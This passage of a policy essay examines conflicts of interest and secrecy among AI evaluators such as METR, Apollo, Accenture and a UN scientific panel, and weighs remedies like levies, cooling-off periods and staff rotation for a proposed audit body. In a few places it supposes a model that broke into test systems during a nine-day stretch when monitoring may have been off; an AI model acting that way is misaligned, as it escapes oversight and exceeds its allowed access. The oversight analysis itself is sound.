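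Only Sweet and Holder had changed employers. A waiting period between the two jobs might have made their knowledge of the 2015 inspections useless, but it would not have stopped Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted to leave. The PCAOB could have let fewer people see the list and chosen some audits at random a few days before each visit, leaving little time for a leak.

### Few inspectors, and well-paid alternatives

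AI evaluators, regulators and developers all recruit from the same small pool. The European Commission's unit has 37 officials, about one for each company that received its first requests for information. By comparison, Silicon Valley Bank alone had 20 examiners by 2021. tportal, citing Politico, reports that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct background in AI safety. The unit's lead on AI safety came from Google, and a former member had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor.

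The Commission does not publish most of its investigators' names. This protects them from pressure and spies, but it also prevents outsiders from checking where the investigators used to work.

Pay is a large part of why recruiting is hard. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised research posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000, while Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers often started at around $300,000, not including shares. A public body that refused to hire anyone who had worked for a developer, or who might want to work for one later, would have few candidates who could tell whether a log had been doctored.

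METR, a private evaluator, has about 35 staff, six of them inside Anthropic. It raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to an August entry in its list of updates. Its website lists foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors, and METR says there that it has taken no funding from AI companies. It does accept free tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models.

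METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the loss of control over AI. It therefore advises Anthropic's regulator while also working with Anthropic at the company's invitation. The AI Office gains advice from people who have seen how a developer works, but it may find it awkward to ask METR for a second opinion on METR's own conclusions.

Other evaluators charge for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends fair payment as part of building a normal evaluation industry. Apollo charges market rates, refuses payment that depends on what it finds, and removes staff from evaluations in which they have a financial interest.

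Accenture, a consulting company that evaluates Anthropic, has closer commercial ties to the developer. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of evaluation organisations, says an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates, a condition Accenture does not meet. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it was supposed to be checking Enron's accounts.

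### The gaps in the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes a standard for independence, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025. Its checklist includes a question about whether anyone on an evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that a person could have left the developer last month, or be holding an offer from it, and still answer no.

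Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, writes that one evaluator in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR worked on the spring report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not include the earlier job. Neither fact shows that anyone slanted a finding, but scientific journals would expect authors to declare such ties. At *PNAS*, the declaration covers the previous 48 months.

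A less familiar problem arises when an auditor has financial ties to a competitor of the company it audits. Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI's models, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the standard's rule against financial control applies only to the company under evaluation, in this case OpenAI. Bak-Coleman prefers the approach of two American heart associations, whose rules let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An auditing body could apply that rule to the panel that decides whether to release a sealed file.

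### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no and rejects Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would often require METR staff who deal with Anthropic to stand aside, because an accountant who has lived with or dated people at a client cannot audit that client.

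Gyges also doubts that 35 people could even record what Anthropic, which employs thousands, is doing. The free tokens count against METR too, because they have a cash value even if METR never sells them.

The argument about donors is the most complicated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest source of charitable money for work on AI risk, and its main funders hold an investment in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but notes that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. He suspects, but says he cannot prove, that everyone expected the money to reach METR.

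A more sensational version spread on social media in the same week. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares indirectly pay for METR's favourable reviews. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to a foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient's chief executive said that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Nobody has traced money from them to METR. Funding is nonetheless concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group whose benchmark index is widely used to compare developers, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone on its *Funders* page. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes similar overlaps of donors, board members and former colleagues among the forum's twelve members.

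METR's policy bars it from accepting donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR also promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. The ban does not cover a foundation whose wealth includes shares in a developer. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also lists METR's own funding and its relationships with developers among the categories of information that can be restricted. There are ordinary reasons for restricting them, such as a donor's wish for privacy, but a sceptical reader needs to see an evaluator's finances most of all.

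The best reply to Gyges is that METR has publicly criticized two of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). People who only wanted to please their friends would not have done that. METR's supporters can also argue that someone outside the field might have missed the problems METR found, and that nobody has to treat it as a replacement for a regulator.

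Commenters on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a LessWrong forum post, disagree about how evaluators affect regulation. One argues that capable evaluators make regulation easier to pass, because legislators can require a service that already exists. Another worries that cooperative evaluations make people in power more complacent than they should be. California's two laws on evaluators fit the first view, since the legislature built on an existing profession, but they also fit the second, since they give evaluators no right of entry.

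Gyges is right about authority and partly right about independence. Friendship and the hope of another invitation would most discourage METR from accusing a named executive, and METR has not publicly made such an accusation. The argument about numbers is weaker, because six people could find out whether the monitoring was on for nine particular days even though they cannot watch all of Anthropic. Gyges also suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would be cheap and would answer more of the criticism than another policy document.

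### The UN panel's donors

These questions also apply to UN bodies. Member states appointed the forty experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from a list the Secretary-General proposed. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel's first report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not state how much each gave or on what conditions. The report also contains no declarations of the members' own interests.

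Tucker and colleagues say that this is not evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the integrity of the panel's members. They object that readers have to take the members' independence on trust. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the panel they studied to publish its own members' declarations, set up a committee that can make members stand aside, and replace national donations with a common pool. They would also separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, a UN office that has its own policies to promote.

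They also criticise the panel's evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but its account of what AI can do relies heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them. Even an auditing body with independent staff and funding would have the same weakness if the developer chose which logs it received.

In the panel's defence, its members serve in a personal capacity, and a new body has to take money from whoever offers it. One of its critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory group that recommended creating it, so at least some of the criticism comes from people who wanted such a panel. The panel holds no company secrets and cannot punish anyone, which limits the harm a biased member could do. An auditing body would need stricter rules, because its members could suppress or sell the nine-day finding.

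### What each remedy protects

Most of the remedies that older inspection bodies use help either secrecy or independence, and several help one at the expense of the other.

| Remedy | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy on developers | Little effect | Helps, if no developer can avoid paying |
| Ban on holding shares | Helps a little, by removing a reason to trade on findings | Helps |
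| Cooling-off period before joining a developer | Helps, because secrets age | Helps, but shrinks the pool of recruits |
| Rotation of inspectors | Hurts, because more people learn each secret | Helps |
| Mixed national teams | Hurts, because more governments may learn each secret | Helps |
| Criminal penalties for leaks | Helps | Can hurt, if staff fear to report a buried finding |

A pooled levy addresses evaluators' incentive to please developers so that they are invited back. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that having developers pay evaluators directly could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business before 2008, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She favors a common fund paid for by companies and governments, which Anthropic also supports. A body with 200 staff at a full cost of $500,000 each,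 plus $50 million for computing and security, would need $150 million a year. If the developers' combined annual revenue were $200 billion, a levy of 0.075 percent would cover it.

A levy fails if the payer can choose who collects it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from one of them, Washington Mutual. Its supervision was lenient, Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency. An AI audit body would have only about six large payers, so it would depend on each of them even more. Governments should therefore collect the money and fix the budget for several years at a time, so that it can't be cut quickly if a developer moves abroad or a minister dislikes a finding.

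Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But the people best able to inspect a developer often come from one, and Koivula and Tlaie note that they usually cannot sell their shares straight away. A strict ban would keep out an engineer who left OpenAI last year and still holds shares. The body could instead hire the engineer at once and, until the shares were sold, assign them only to companies other than OpenAI and its competitors. Competitors would be excluded because a harsh report on one could raise the value of the engineer's shares.

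Congress imposed a cooling-off rule on American bank examiners in 2004, after an OCC examiner took a senior job at Riggs, a bank with serious money-laundering problems that he had supervised. A senior examiner who was responsible for a bank for at least two months of their final year may not work for that bank for a year after leaving. In AI, a year is long enough for many training secrets to lose their value, but also for an engineer's skills to become outdated, so the body would probably have to pay people during the wait. One paid year after every four years of service would add 25 percent to its salary costs. If it didn't pay, it would mostly attract people who could afford a year without a salary or whom no developer wanted to hire.

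Rotating staff makes secrets harder to keep because more people learn them. Suppose a team of 20 watches each developer. If the body replaces the whole team every three years, 60 people learn that developer's secrets over nine years, instead of 20. If each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking at some point, the chance of at least one leak rises from 18 to 45 percent. The OCC's practice of replacing only the examiner-in-charge is a good compromise. It changes the person who signs the findings, who is under the most pressure to be friendly, and adds only two people over nine years instead of 40.

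Mixed national teams pose the same problem between states. If inspectors from the United States, China and Europe all read the nine days of logs, no single government can suppress the finding, but three intelligence services may learn how the model broke into test systems. UNSCOM shows that this danger is real. The body could have a mixed team decide whether the rule was broken using records that show only whether monitoring was on, and let only a smaller group of permanent employees read the transcripts. Some risk would remain, because those employees would still have nationalities and some would eventually return to their home countries.

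Restricting access within an evaluator makes leaks less likely but also makes it harder for colleagues to check the work. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. If all six embedded evaluators became too friendly with Anthropic, their colleagues would have no raw evidence to contradict them. One reviewer from outside the team, with full access and no other dealings with the developer, could check the team's work.

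Criminal penalties are much better suited to people like Wada, who leaked for personal advantage, than to the dissenting chemical weapons inspectors, who believed their superiors were hiding the truth. A law that treated the two alike would discourage an inspector from revealing that the body had quietly dropped the nine-day finding. The law should exempt anyone who takes a concern to the independent reviewer or a judge, and should punish a developer that solicits or uses a leak more heavily than the person who supplied it. International officials usually have immunity for what they do in their jobs, so the founding treaty would also have to specify who can lift it, and the inspector's home government should not be able to block that decision.
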